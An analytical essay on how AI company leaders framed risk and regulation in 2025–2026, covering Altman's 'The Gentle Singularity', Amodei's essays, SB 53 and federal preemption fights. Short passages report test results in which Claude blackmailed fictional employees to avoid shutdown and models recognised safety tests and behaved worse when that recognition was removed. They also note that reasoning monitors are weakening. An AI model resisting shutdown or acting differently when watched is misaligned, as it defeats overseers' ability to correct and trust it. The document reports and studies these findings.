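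By the six coding questions, the main problem in the 2025 testimony was that America might lose its lead, and the causes were scarce energy, scarce chips and bad regulation. Altman blamed nobody for the danger of AI itself. His remedy was more infrastructure and a light federal framework, with industry leading on standards. He still gave some warnings, telling Senator Gary Peters that AI might change jobs faster than earlier technologies had, and Senator John Fetterman that people should approach the next stage with "humility and some caution".

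### Amodei, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Suleyman

Three weeks after the hearing, Amodei warned that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. He said on television that he was "raising the alarm". The warning was more specific and easier to test than most warnings of extinction, and it concerned something voters already worried about. But he published no calculation behind the figures, and a company that sells AI to employers may benefit from telling them how much work AI can do.

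In April Demis Hassabis told the American programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help to end all disease within about a decade. He also gave warnings. The Future of Life Institute quotes him telling Time magazine that AI, like nuclear energy, "could also be terribly destructive". He thought AGI was a "handful of years away" and called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". He argued for international standards, a research body like CERN (the European physics laboratory) and an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. But Hassabis did not control Google's lobbying. The parent company asked Washington to override the states, and its chief executive talked about the risk of missing out.

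Mark Zuckerberg published a short letter called "Personal Superintelligence" on 30 July. He wrote that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves slowly and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He wanted everyone to have an assistant that knew them well and helped them pursue their own goals. He said other companies wanted to use superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work, leaving people to live on handouts from what it produced. He presented central control as the problem and a product Meta planned to sell or give away as the remedy, with individuals deciding how to use it. He did not say who would decide whether the product was safe. He conceded that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released for anyone to download. This was a change from 2016, when he called fear of an AI takeover hysterical.

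Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who ran Microsoft's AI division, wrote more directly about control. In August he urged developers not to build systems that seem conscious, because people might campaign for the systems' rights. In November he proposed "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI built for particular purposes such as medical diagnosis, with limits on how far it could act alone. He wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how people would contain a system designed to keep getting smarter. Microsoft had just renegotiated its contract with OpenAI, which had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently, so Suleyman was also explaining why customers should want Microsoft's version. The limits he proposed were design choices that a company could reverse if a competitor pulled ahead.

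### How openly each company discussed extreme risk

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an indicator comparing what companies and their leaders said about extreme risks. The institute used its own judgement to describe each company in a sentence or two, and listed quotations as evidence. It did not score the indicator separately, but outside experts considered this material, along with much else, when they gave the companies letter grades for broader areas of safety.

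| Company | Company communications | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regularly discuss extreme risks | Regularly |
| OpenAI | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Google DeepMind | Rarely | Regularly at DeepMind, but not at Google |
| Meta | Rarely | Rarely |
| xAI | Do not | Elon Musk has a record of raising concerns |
| DeepSeek | Do not | Do not |

Separating companies from their leaders is useful because it shows that Musk and Hassabis said things that mostly did not appear in their companies' publications. But the institute isn't a neutral observer. It organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and it rewarded frequent warnings without testing whether they were accurate. Some of its evidence was also old. The Zuckerberg quotations came from 2024, and a Hassabis remark that it dated to 2024 came from an October 2023 article.

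In an update later in the year, the Future of Life Institute judged that Altman had tempered his warnings, citing his June essay "The Gentle Singularity". The same update quotes a statement OpenAI published that November, which is considerably darker than Altman's testimony to senators, in which he said very little about catastrophe. The company called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and said that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to control them. It also said that research might help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

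### The ten-year ban and SB 53

On 22 May the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws regulating AI. Amodei argued against the ban in the New York Times on 5 June, calling it "too blunt an instrument" for a technology changing so fast. He feared the ban would stop the states from acting while Congress did nothing.

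Amodei proposed a federal law requiring the developers of the most powerful models to publish how they tested for serious dangers and what they did about them. Once passed, he wrote, the law could override state laws. Amodei and OpenAI therefore both accepted preemption in principle, but Amodei, unlike OpenAI, wanted a binding federal rule in place before the states lost their powers. His proposed rule was weaker than the compulsory safety tests before release that he had recommended to the Senate in 2023.

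State attorneys general and Republican governors also opposed the ban. Senators tried tying it to federal broadband money, then shortening it to five years, but the compromise collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

California then passed SB 53, Scott Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047. The bill drew on a report by the experts Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047, and he signed it on 29 September. Its main duties fell on developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had annual revenue above $500 million. They had to publish a safety plan and follow it, report on new models when they released them, and protect whistleblowers. They also had to tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. Anthropic had asked for the 15-day limit during the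 debate over SB 1047. The state could fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, but the law did not impose a general duty to take reasonable care or require companies to be able to shut their models down.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed up to comparable federal or European ones. Industry groups opposed the bill. After Newsom signed it, OpenAI welcomed the possibility of aligning it with federal policy, and Meta called it a positive step. As with SB 1047, Anthropic already did much of what the law required, but it still broke with most of the industry by backing a state law while its competitors wanted the federal government to stop states from passing such laws.

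### Who moved first

Altman mostly followed the politicians on licences. Senators of both parties backed a new agency in 2023, as Pillsbury notes, and he agreed with them. By May 2025 Trump had cancelled Biden's order, Vance had given his speech in Paris, and the chairman questioning Altman considered even voluntary guidance sinister. Altman agreed with much of that too. But he had started to become less supportive of regulation by November 2023, well before the administration changed.

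It is harder to tell who influenced whom on preemption. OpenAI had opposed state regulation of catastrophic risk in August 2024, before Trump won the election, so it did not simply adopt the new administration's view. Its March request for preemption also came about two months before the House put a ban on state regulation into the budget bill. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) predicted at the time that the issue would set off the year's most pivotal AI policy debate. But Cruz had been promoting the early internet as a model since 2024, as Smith reminded him at the hearing, and Google also wanted preemption. The dates are consistent with OpenAI having influenced Congress, but also with both having already been moving towards preemption.

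The Senate's vote showed that the companies could not rely on legislators to follow them. Weeks later, in August, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a campaign fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. It would support candidates who wanted one national framework and oppose those who favoured strict state rules. Meta set up its own funds for state elections. OpenAI itself did not pay for Leading the Future, but Brockman's role made that hard for outsiders to see. In November the fund chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety bill for frontier models.

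Congress again declined to pass preemption that December, when supporters tried to add it to a defence bill. Trump then directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court. Only Congress could override the states, as Lehane had said in March, so SB 53 still took effect in January 2026.

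## June 2025: Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" and the claim that change will be gradual

Altman published "The Gentle Singularity" on his blog on 10 June 2025, a month after his second Senate hearing. He did not mention the ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate was then considering.

In discussions of AI, the singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control, so calling it gentle is already an argument. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a newsletter post for supporters of faster economic growth, took Altman's essay seriously but called him "hardly a disinterested observer" and noted that he starts persuading readers in the title.

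### From takeoff to a "brain for the world"

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the edge of a black hole, past which nothing can return, and a takeoff is the period when AI begins to improve very quickly. He then pointed out how ordinary life still was, since robots did not walk the streets and people still died of disease. He expected AI systems to produce new insights in 2026, and perhaps robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027. In the 2030s, people would still love their families and swim in lakes, although intelligence and energy would be "wildly abundant".

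Altman argued that people adjust quickly, so that "wonders become routine" and then become the minimum anyone expects. In his example, people who are amazed that a computer can write a beautiful paragraph soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel.

He also described several ways in which progress in AI leads to more progress. AI helps researchers build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Money from AI pays for more data centres, and robots may one day run the mines and factories that make more robots. He wrote that if AI let researchers do ten years' work in a year, or in a month, the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different".

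Altman discusses danger mostly near the end of the essay, where he proposes a two-step plan. The first step is to solve the alignment problem, which means guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. The second is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without too much control by any person, company or country. He then says that the AI industry is building "a brain for the world" and that intelligence too cheap to meter is "well within grasp". Less than nine months earlier, he had said that nobody should take the phrase "too cheap to meter" literally.

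About 135 of the essay's 1,740 words (8 per cent) are about danger of any kind, including lost jobs. The words "risk", "law" and "regulation" never appear. Altman asked nothing specific of governments. He mentioned "good governance" in brackets and said a richer world could consider new policies, but did not name any.

| Question | Altman, June 2025 |
|---|---|
| What is the problem? | Unsolved alignment; concentrated control of superintelligence; whole classes of jobs disappearing |
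| What causes it? | Mostly not stated; the one example is social media feeds that exploit short-term preferences |
| Whom does the speaker hold responsible? | Nobody in particular |
| What remedy? | Solve alignment, then spread superintelligence widely |
| How fast will change come? | The takeoff has begun and will accelerate, but living through it will feel manageable |
| Who should decide? | "Society" sets broad bounds, and users choose within them |

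### Why Altman expected people to adapt

Altman did not set out his reasoning formally, but it runs roughly like this:

1. AI improves along one smooth curve, without a sudden break.
2. People soon get used to each new ability, as they did with ChatGPT.
3. After earlier upheavals, such as the industrial revolution, people found new work and new things to want.
4. AI will make the world richer so quickly that societies can consider policies they could not afford before.
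5. Developers will solve alignment and then spread superintelligence widely.
6. Society is resilient, and will learn quickly from the mistakes it makes.

Altman therefore concluded that society would adapt and that the transition would feel "impressive but manageable". In 2023, when he first defended releasing AI in steps, he had said only that a gradual transition would be better than a sudden one, not that the transition would feel gradual.

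The evidence for the second premise comes from systems much weaker than the ones Altman was predicting. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a nearly line-by-line newsletter reply, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the world would become strange once such systems were built, not when they were merely close. He also doubted that people had adapted even to existing AI, and thought most were busy and had found ways to ignore it. He considered still being able to enjoy families and lakes a very low bar, because people enjoyed both in 1000 BCE.

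Past technological change is weaker evidence for Altman's view than it seems. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people as the most capable workers for everything else, whereas a superintelligent system could do the new jobs too. Mowshowitz compared this with chess, where people first beat computers and then lost to them. For a short time a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone, but eventually the person added nothing. He agreed that people can adapt to a great deal, but said they can't adapt to something that kills them or takes the resources they need to live.

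The fourth premise is plausible, but a richer society does not automatically share its wealth. The journalist Matt Yglesias wished that Altman would say which policies he had in mind. Mowshowitz partly defended Altman's silence, arguing that anyone who proposes painful trade-offs before people see the need for them invites attack. That is a good reason for a chief executive to keep quiet, but it means voters don't know which policies to prepare for.

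Most of the argument depends on the fifth premise, and Altman gave no method for solving alignment, no test of success and no plan in case superintelligence arrived before then. Mowshowitz said the alignment plan amounted to "solve alignment". He also called the two steps contradictory, since an AI that follows what people collectively want will sometimes have to refuse what one user wants. The steps need not conflict if users are free within limits, as Altman proposed, but he did not say who would set the limits. Eli Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had the more basic worry that developers may be unable to make a superintelligent system reliably pursue any goal. The example of a social media feed suggests that they only have to choose a better goal, because a feed does pursue the goal its company gave it.

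### Smooth, slow and controlled

Someone who calls AI progress gradual may mean any of three things: that it is smooth, with no sudden jumps; that it is slow, with its effects spread over enough time for people to respond; or that it is controlled, with people able to change course throughout. Smooth progress can still be very fast, and people can lose the ability to stop even slow progress.

Altman claimed the first, and wrote about the second mostly in terms of how change would feel. Readers could easily think he had claimed more. TechRadar reported that he seemed to be trying hard to present AI progress as "a gentle curve rather than a rapid acceleration", although he had written that the rate of progress would keep accelerating.

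Progress can be smooth and still be very fast. Suppose AI can do tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and the length of the tasks it can do doubles every four months. On a logarithmic chart, where each doubling takes up the same height, this progress is a straight line.

| Time since a bill's introduction | Length of task | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | – |
| 1 year | 8 hours, or one working day | 8 times |
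| 2 years | 64 hours, or 8 working days | 64 times |
| 3 years | 512 hours, or 64 working days | 512 times |

If the law takes two or three years to pass, a law written for the first system will apply to one that can do tasks 64 or 512 times as long, respectively. That wouldn't be unusually slow. In California, about 23 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53, taking effect. At the same rate of growth, tasks would have become about 54 times as long in that time.

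Altman wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". The example confirms this, since the task length grew by 52.5 minutes over the past year, from 7.5 minutes to one hour, and will grow by seven hours over the next. But next year's increase is eight times as large as the one people have just got used to, which weakens his second premise.

How much warning people get also depends on speed. Suppose a fault first becomes visible when AI has a tenth of the ability that would make the fault catastrophic. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3), so if ability doubled every four months, people would have about 13 months. Work on a law that takes two years would have to start 11 months before the fault became visible. If ability doubled once a year, growth would be just as smooth, but people would have 40 months, and legislators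 could wait for evidence.

The faster research Altman mentions would make the problem worse. If researchers did ten years' work in one year, they would do 20 years' work at the old pace during the two years it took to pass a law. If they did ten years' work in a month, they would do 240 years' work in that time. The loop he called larval has since grown. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was publicly describing how AI sped up its research.

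Altman could fairly answer that the effects of AI arrive more slowly than its abilities, because companies take years to reorganise and people are slow to change their habits. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published that November, predicted that daily life would "still feel surprisingly constant" despite rapid progress. Slow adoption protects people from harms that need millions of users, such as mass unemployment, but offers little protection from harm that a single attacker or laboratory could cause.

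Progress may not be smooth either. In February 2025 Altman (2025) wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to build and run it, so that each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount, and that the gains were "continuous and predictable". But a predictable average does not show when a model will learn a particular skill. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved enormously by GPT-6.2.

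That looks more like a plateau and a cliff than one smooth curve. But perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, and most of OpenAI's progress before 2026 came from later stages, so overall ability may have risen more evenly. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the company admits it tested the models on little text.

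In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert at about 20 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Even on Erdil's estimate, a plan that works only if change is slow would have a roughly one in five chance of failing within about two years.

### Losing control a little at a time

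Suppose that Altman was right about both smoothness and speed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could still lose control for good, without any sudden jump or any AI that plots against them. Their argument has six claims, which in brief are these:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
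2. People keep these systems on their side by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work, people lose much of their influence.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Losses spread, because companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence politics and culture.
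6. In the end people cannot command resources or affect what happens, and may even struggle to survive.

Wages have made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, and governments need the taxes that workers pay. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. They expect competition to drive the change, since a company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that did not.

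People might notice this too late to stop it. Suppose the economy grows by 6 per cent a year while the share that goes to wages falls by two percentage points a year, from 60 per cent. Total wages would rise for thirteen years, by about a fifth, before they began to fall. By then workers would receive only 34 per cent of a much larger economy, and the owners of AI would have far more money to spend on keeping things that way.

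This argument is a serious problem for Altman because it applies even if both steps of his plan succeed. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Giving everybody cheap AI would not make anybody's work necessary, and people might live comfortably on shares or government payments while their influence shrank. But the six claims describe tendencies without giving probabilities, and voters could use the power they still have to tax AI companies or reserve some decisions for people. The argument also depends on AI outperforming people at almost everything, which Altman can hardly dispute because he predicts superintelligence.

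Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios leave out how societies behave. People interpret a new technology, organise for or against it and change its course. English workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and again in the early 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. European, American and Chinese institutions also differ so much that a single worldwide path seems unlikely. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of superintelligence causes enough upheaval to redirect AI development, possibly before the technology arrives.

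The criticism fits Altman's essay at least as well, although Jedlička was not writing about Altman. In Altman's account, society adapts without anybody striking, rioting or voting a government out. He offered the industrial revolution as a reassuring example of job change and did not mention that workers broke machines. A public backlash is a reason for some hope about the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it might force governments to act. But it also implies that people might keep control only through a transition that was not very gentle, contrary to Altman's account. Jedlička does not estimate how strong any of these forces are, though, and accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out.

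### What early release and calm can achieve

Early release does reveal faults. On 30 September 2025 OpenAI launched an app for making and sharing videos generated by its new model, Sora 2. Altman admitted that the app could become an addictive feed, which he had used in June as an example of misaligned AI. He promised to change or close it if it did not improve users' lives. Within four days, after hearing from copyright owners, he announced that they would get more control over how people used their characters. He wrote that the company had discussed the issue at length before the launch but could now "do more than just theorize". He expected the company to make more missteps and fix them quickly.

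OpenAI fixed the problem quickly because it ran the app and could change its rules, but it did so after people had already been making the videos. Fixing the problem afterward would not work for a model that helped someone release a virus.

A deeper reason to learn from experience is that theory cannot yet replace it. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) explained that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. Testing may therefore matter even more than the methods used to align a model. He added that progress in safety had often come from work on more capable systems.

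But the same essay shows a weakness in this defence. OpenAI checks its models mainly by monitoring their written reasoning, and Pachocki reported that this was becoming less reliable. He expected further "capability jumps" in the next few years and wrote, "I am concerned no one is prepared". He wanted compulsory safety standards for continued development. If models become harder to monitor, releasing them in steps will reveal fewer of their faults while the harm those faults could do grows.

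Panic can also do harm. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank will fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. Frightened governments might likewise pass bad laws, or hurry to build powerful AI before a rival does. Speaking calmly can help prevent this. But customers trust a bank mainly because somebody else inspects it and guarantees their deposits. Reassurance from the bank's president is worth much less, and Altman's essay offered reassurance without proposing an outside inspector for AI companies.

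### Rules before harm or after it

Someone who read only "The Gentle Singularity" would probably expect most rules to be made after harm had occurred. Altman wrote that "some things will go really wrong" but that society would learn and adapt, and that a new social contract would emerge over decades. He wanted alignment solved before superintelligence became widely available, but he left this to developers and named nobody to check their work. He wanted a public conversation about "broad bounds" to start soon, but those bounds applied to what users could do with AI, and he proposed none for the companies that build it.

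Mowshowitz found it hard not to read the essay as asking governments to leave OpenAI alone. Altman never wrote that, though it would fit what he had told the Senate in May. OpenAI was more explicit in November 2025, when it described two possible futures. If AI developed like earlier technologies, most models and uses should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens", and certainly not a patchwork of state laws. If superintelligence arrived faster than society could adapt, people "should also not expect typical regulation to be able to do much". OpenAI did call for shared safety standards among labs, cooperation with government agencies in several countries and accountability to public institutions, but its account left legislators little to do in either future.

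The second future is a good argument for passing laws early, while they can still work. By the end of 2026 Altman had moved some way towards that view. OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026), Altman was not highly confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well.

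## January to June 2026: Amodei's warnings and his move from disclosure to binding rules

In January 2026, seven months after Altman promised a gentle singularity, Dario Amodei published a much more frightening essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". He wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to handle it. Yet he asked lawmakers to demand little more from AI companies than disclosure. By June he had decided that disclosure was no longer enough, and he called for compulsory outside testing and for the government to have the power to block unsafe models.

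### Fifty million geniuses

Amodei asked readers to imagine advising a government on national security in about 2027, when a new country suddenly appears. Its 50 million inhabitants are all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and they think ten times as fast as anyone else. The country stands for copies of an AI model running in a data centre. He thought AI this powerful might be only one or two years away, and very probably no more than a few. He listed five kinds of danger:

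- The AI might have goals of its own and take control, which he called "autonomy risks".
- Terrorists or lone attackers might use obedient AI to kill on a huge scale.
- A government or company might use AI to seize power or to make its rule permanent.
- Even peaceful AI might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands.
- Very fast scientific progress might have harmful effects that nobody foresaw.

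Comparing AI to a foreign country makes people think more about defence and rival powers, and less about whether a company should create such a thing. The comparison may also understate the danger. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, pointed out that 50 million geniuses would immediately start building better AI, so the country wouldn't stay at that level for years. Amodei did discuss AI that builds its own successors, but mainly to explain why powerful AI might come soon and why whoever led might stay ahead.

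Amodei rejected two extreme views about AI autonomy. The first is that AI can't turn on its makers because companies train it to obey. Anthropic's own tests count against this. In one experiment, its model Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down, and other companies' models often did the same. The second is that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Amodei found this too theoretical. He thought the danger was real because training can go wrong in many strange ways, but that nobody can show from first principles that disaster is inevitable or even probable.

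Amodei argued that AI could give the skill to make biological weapons to people who want to use them. He said the people who can already release a plague are mostly highly trained scientists with good careers, who rarely want to. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

This would matter even if attackers were very rare. As an invented example, suppose ten people a year try to start a pandemic, each with a one in 1,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 per cent a year, or 10 per cent over a decade. If AI triples each attacker's chance, the risk rises to about 3 per cent a year and 26 per cent over a decade. Amodei raised what he considered the best objection, that most people who want to kill at random may lack the patience for months of laboratory work,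 but he called this "very flimsy protection".

Amodei still wrote that "our odds are good" if people acted decisively and carefully, but he gave no figure, so readers can't tell whether he meant 60 per cent or 99 per cent.

### Why he asked for so little

Amodei set three rules for discussing these risks: avoid "doomerism", acknowledge uncertainty, and intervene as surgically as possible. By doomerism he meant believing that disaster is inevitable, and also thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". He got from a severe diagnosis to a modest remedy roughly like this:

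1. Powerful AI may be close, but nobody knows which dangers will appear or what form they will take.
2. Legislators who write detailed rules too early will probably target the wrong things. Anthropic had repeatedly made this mistake in its own voluntary safety policy.
3. People who demand extreme action without evidence cause a backlash. Amodei thought this had happened after 2023 and 2024, when some of the least sensible voices got the most attention.
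4. Governments should therefore start by making companies publish their safety practices and test results, and write stronger rules if the evidence supports them.

Laws of this kind already existed in California, which had passed SB 53, and in New York, which had passed the similar RAISE Act.

The record of state legislation partly supports the third step. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey of laws and bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strongest state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. But this doesn't show that alarmism was to blame, because industry lobbying would produce the same pattern, and Anthropic itself had asked California to weaken SB 1047. Mowshowitz thought the backlash came mainly from a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake.

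The fourth step conflicts with Amodei's own diagnosis. He reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's safety tests. In another experiment, researchers altered a model's internal workings to stop it recognising that it was being tested, and it behaved worse. If dangerous models behave well in tests, legislators won't see the evidence they are waiting for, even if companies publish every result. Amodei hoped that researchers would solve this by learning to examine models' internal workings, but he did not suggest what governments should do if researchers couldn't.

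As in "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed much tighter limits on his company's foreign competitors than on his company. He wanted America to stop selling advanced chips and chip-making tools to China, which he called perhaps the most important single action available. He considered stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because other companies or authoritarian governments would carry on. But he thought that without the chips, China might fall a few years behind, and democracies could use some of that time to build AI more carefully. He also suggested treating some uses of AI for repression as crimes against humanity.

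### The dispute over "doomerism"

People more worried than Amodei objected to the word. Mowshowitz called it a slur that let Amodei dismiss those who think catastrophe likely without answering their arguments. Amodei did say that many people had thought about AI risk soberly for years, but he didn't name the people he was criticising. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, complained that this made the charge hard to answer.

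Amodei had also said that the pessimists assume an AI obsessed with a single narrow goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that an AI with 100 goals would have just as much use for the land and energy people need as an AI with one. Yudkowsky seems right, but his point doesn't settle how likely training is to produce such an AI. Amodei thought that models pick up a wide range of human-like motives from their training text, and so might be less single-minded in pursuing power.

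Stewart's best point was about the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic had written that it should assume the situation might be very dangerous unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Amodei now wrote that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". But the 2023 statement was about how Anthropic itself should act, while Amodei was discussing what governments should force on everyone, including people who doubted the risk. He still thought a credible risk was enough for Anthropic to accept significant costs. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves the public exposed to companies less careful than Anthropic, which were the ones that worried him most.

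Mowshowitz also disliked the term "autonomy risks", which sounds much milder than "AI takeover" or "everyone dies". This is one of the few cases where an AI leader's choice of words comes close to equivalence framing, because the milder and harsher terms can describe the same event.

Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, took Amodei's essay as a reason to worry less. Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, welcomed the three rules while noting that Amodei had a large financial stake in AI policy. Frazier thought Congress had not yet learned to avoid doomerism, and gave the example of lawmakers who asked him about "the immediate demise of entire jobs". Amodei didn't expect entire jobs to disappear immediately, but he repeated his 2025 warning about entry-level office jobs in his essay.

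### What changed by June

On 10 June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "now the risks are clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced in April and that was unusually good at cyber attack and defence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic had argued Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly. Amodei wrote that such models could disrupt banks, infrastructure and national security. He thought biological risks might follow soon, and serious autonomy risks not long after.

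Mythos also changed politics. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) described a remarkable shift among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. So Amodei now had the evidence and the political opening he had lacked in January. He had written then that a public backlash against AI was brewing but unfocused. In June he listed a backlash against unregulated AI among the reasons policymakers were ready to act.

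| Question | "The Adolescence of Technology", January | "Policy on the AI Exponential", June |
|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | AI that could rebel, help mass murderers, entrench dictators or destroy jobs | The same dangers, with serious cyber risks already present |
| What causes it? | Unpredictable training, cheap expertise and a race for money and power | AI that improves much faster than governments can act |
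| Whom does the speaker hold responsible? | Chiefly China's government, careless AI companies and complacent policymakers | Governments and AI companies, neither of which he would trust without checks |
| What remedy for advanced models? | Published safety plans and test results, with stronger rules if evidence appears | Compulsory outside testing, security standards and a power to block or withdraw models |
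| What other remedies? | Chip controls, progressive taxes and defences against disease | Tighter chip controls, a coalition of democracies, help for workers and faster drug approval |
| How fast will change come? | Powerful AI possibly in one to two years | Powerful AI likely if progress continues for a year or two |
| Who should decide? | Companies at first, with legislators stepping in as they learn more | Government, advised by outside evaluators and limited by law |

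Amodei now wanted rules for AI like those for cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. He based his proposal mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If AI came to look more like nuclear material than aircraft, he wrote, governments might need stricter rules, but he did not want to go beyond the evidence.

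Mythos is strong evidence of a cyber danger, but much weaker evidence about the other three. In January, Amodei had mentioned cyber attacks only briefly, explaining that they were less likely to kill people and that defenders might keep up. The danger that changed his mind five months later was therefore one he had treated as secondary, which is awkward for his January approach. This supports his claim that nobody can predict which risks will come first, but it is also a reason not to wait for each one to appear.

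Amodei defended his earlier support for disclosure by saying that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew how best to test for the risks. But his June proposal partly returned to the compulsory tests he had recommended to the Senate in July 2023, after a period when his company had asked for less. If a federal testing law took the 23 months that California needed to get from SB 1047 to SB 53, it would take effect in May 2028, close to the end of the "year or two" in which he expected powerful AI.

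### How much the plan resembles aviation

Axios headlined its article *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), but the detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay was more cautious. Companies would test their own models, publish a risk report at least every six months, and regularly hire an outside evaluator to examine the models and publish a review of the report. Anthropic did not propose that companies get permission before each release, whereas a regulator must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers.

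A government agency could act if a company skipped these steps, if its evaluator lacked independence or access, or if either the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, stop the company from deploying further models or, in extreme cases, restrict one already in use. Anthropic presented these as options and said policymakers could start with something lighter. It suggested that, to prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court or might not be allowed to act on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second limit, an agency that thought a model was dangerous could do little if the company and its evaluator had followed the rules and disagreed with that assessment.

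Even so, Anthropic proposed much more outside checking than the chemical industry did under Responsible Care. Anthropic recognised that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator and suggested assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases.

David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. In August Fortune (2026) quoted him predicting long queues of models awaiting approval, and a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same limits. Amodei had made a similar complaint about drug regulation in his June essay, writing that approval typically takes seven to eight years. Anthropic's framework largely avoids the queue because it doesn't require approval in advance, but that requirement is what makes aircraft certification so protective.

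Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, made the opposite objection, arguing that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment. A company can use a dangerous model internally long before selling it, and automated AI research is mostly internal use. Anthropic wanted companies to report on such use and protect their models from theft. But its plan allowed only a model's deployment to be blocked, not its training, so it would do little about an AI that escaped or misbehaved during development.

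Frazier had already questioned in January who would bear the costs. SB 53 and the RAISE Act spare companies with lower revenues, but start-ups disputed that this freed them from the burden. Frazier warned that costly or vague safety rules could favour established firms and so worsen the concentration of power that Amodei feared. He also wanted laws to expire unless legislators had evidence that they worked.

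Anthropic's June framework would cover developers that used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and that either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Few start-ups would meet those conditions. But a small firm might eventually build a dangerous model cheaply and fall outside the rules, and Anthropic accepted that the threshold might have to depend on what a model can do.

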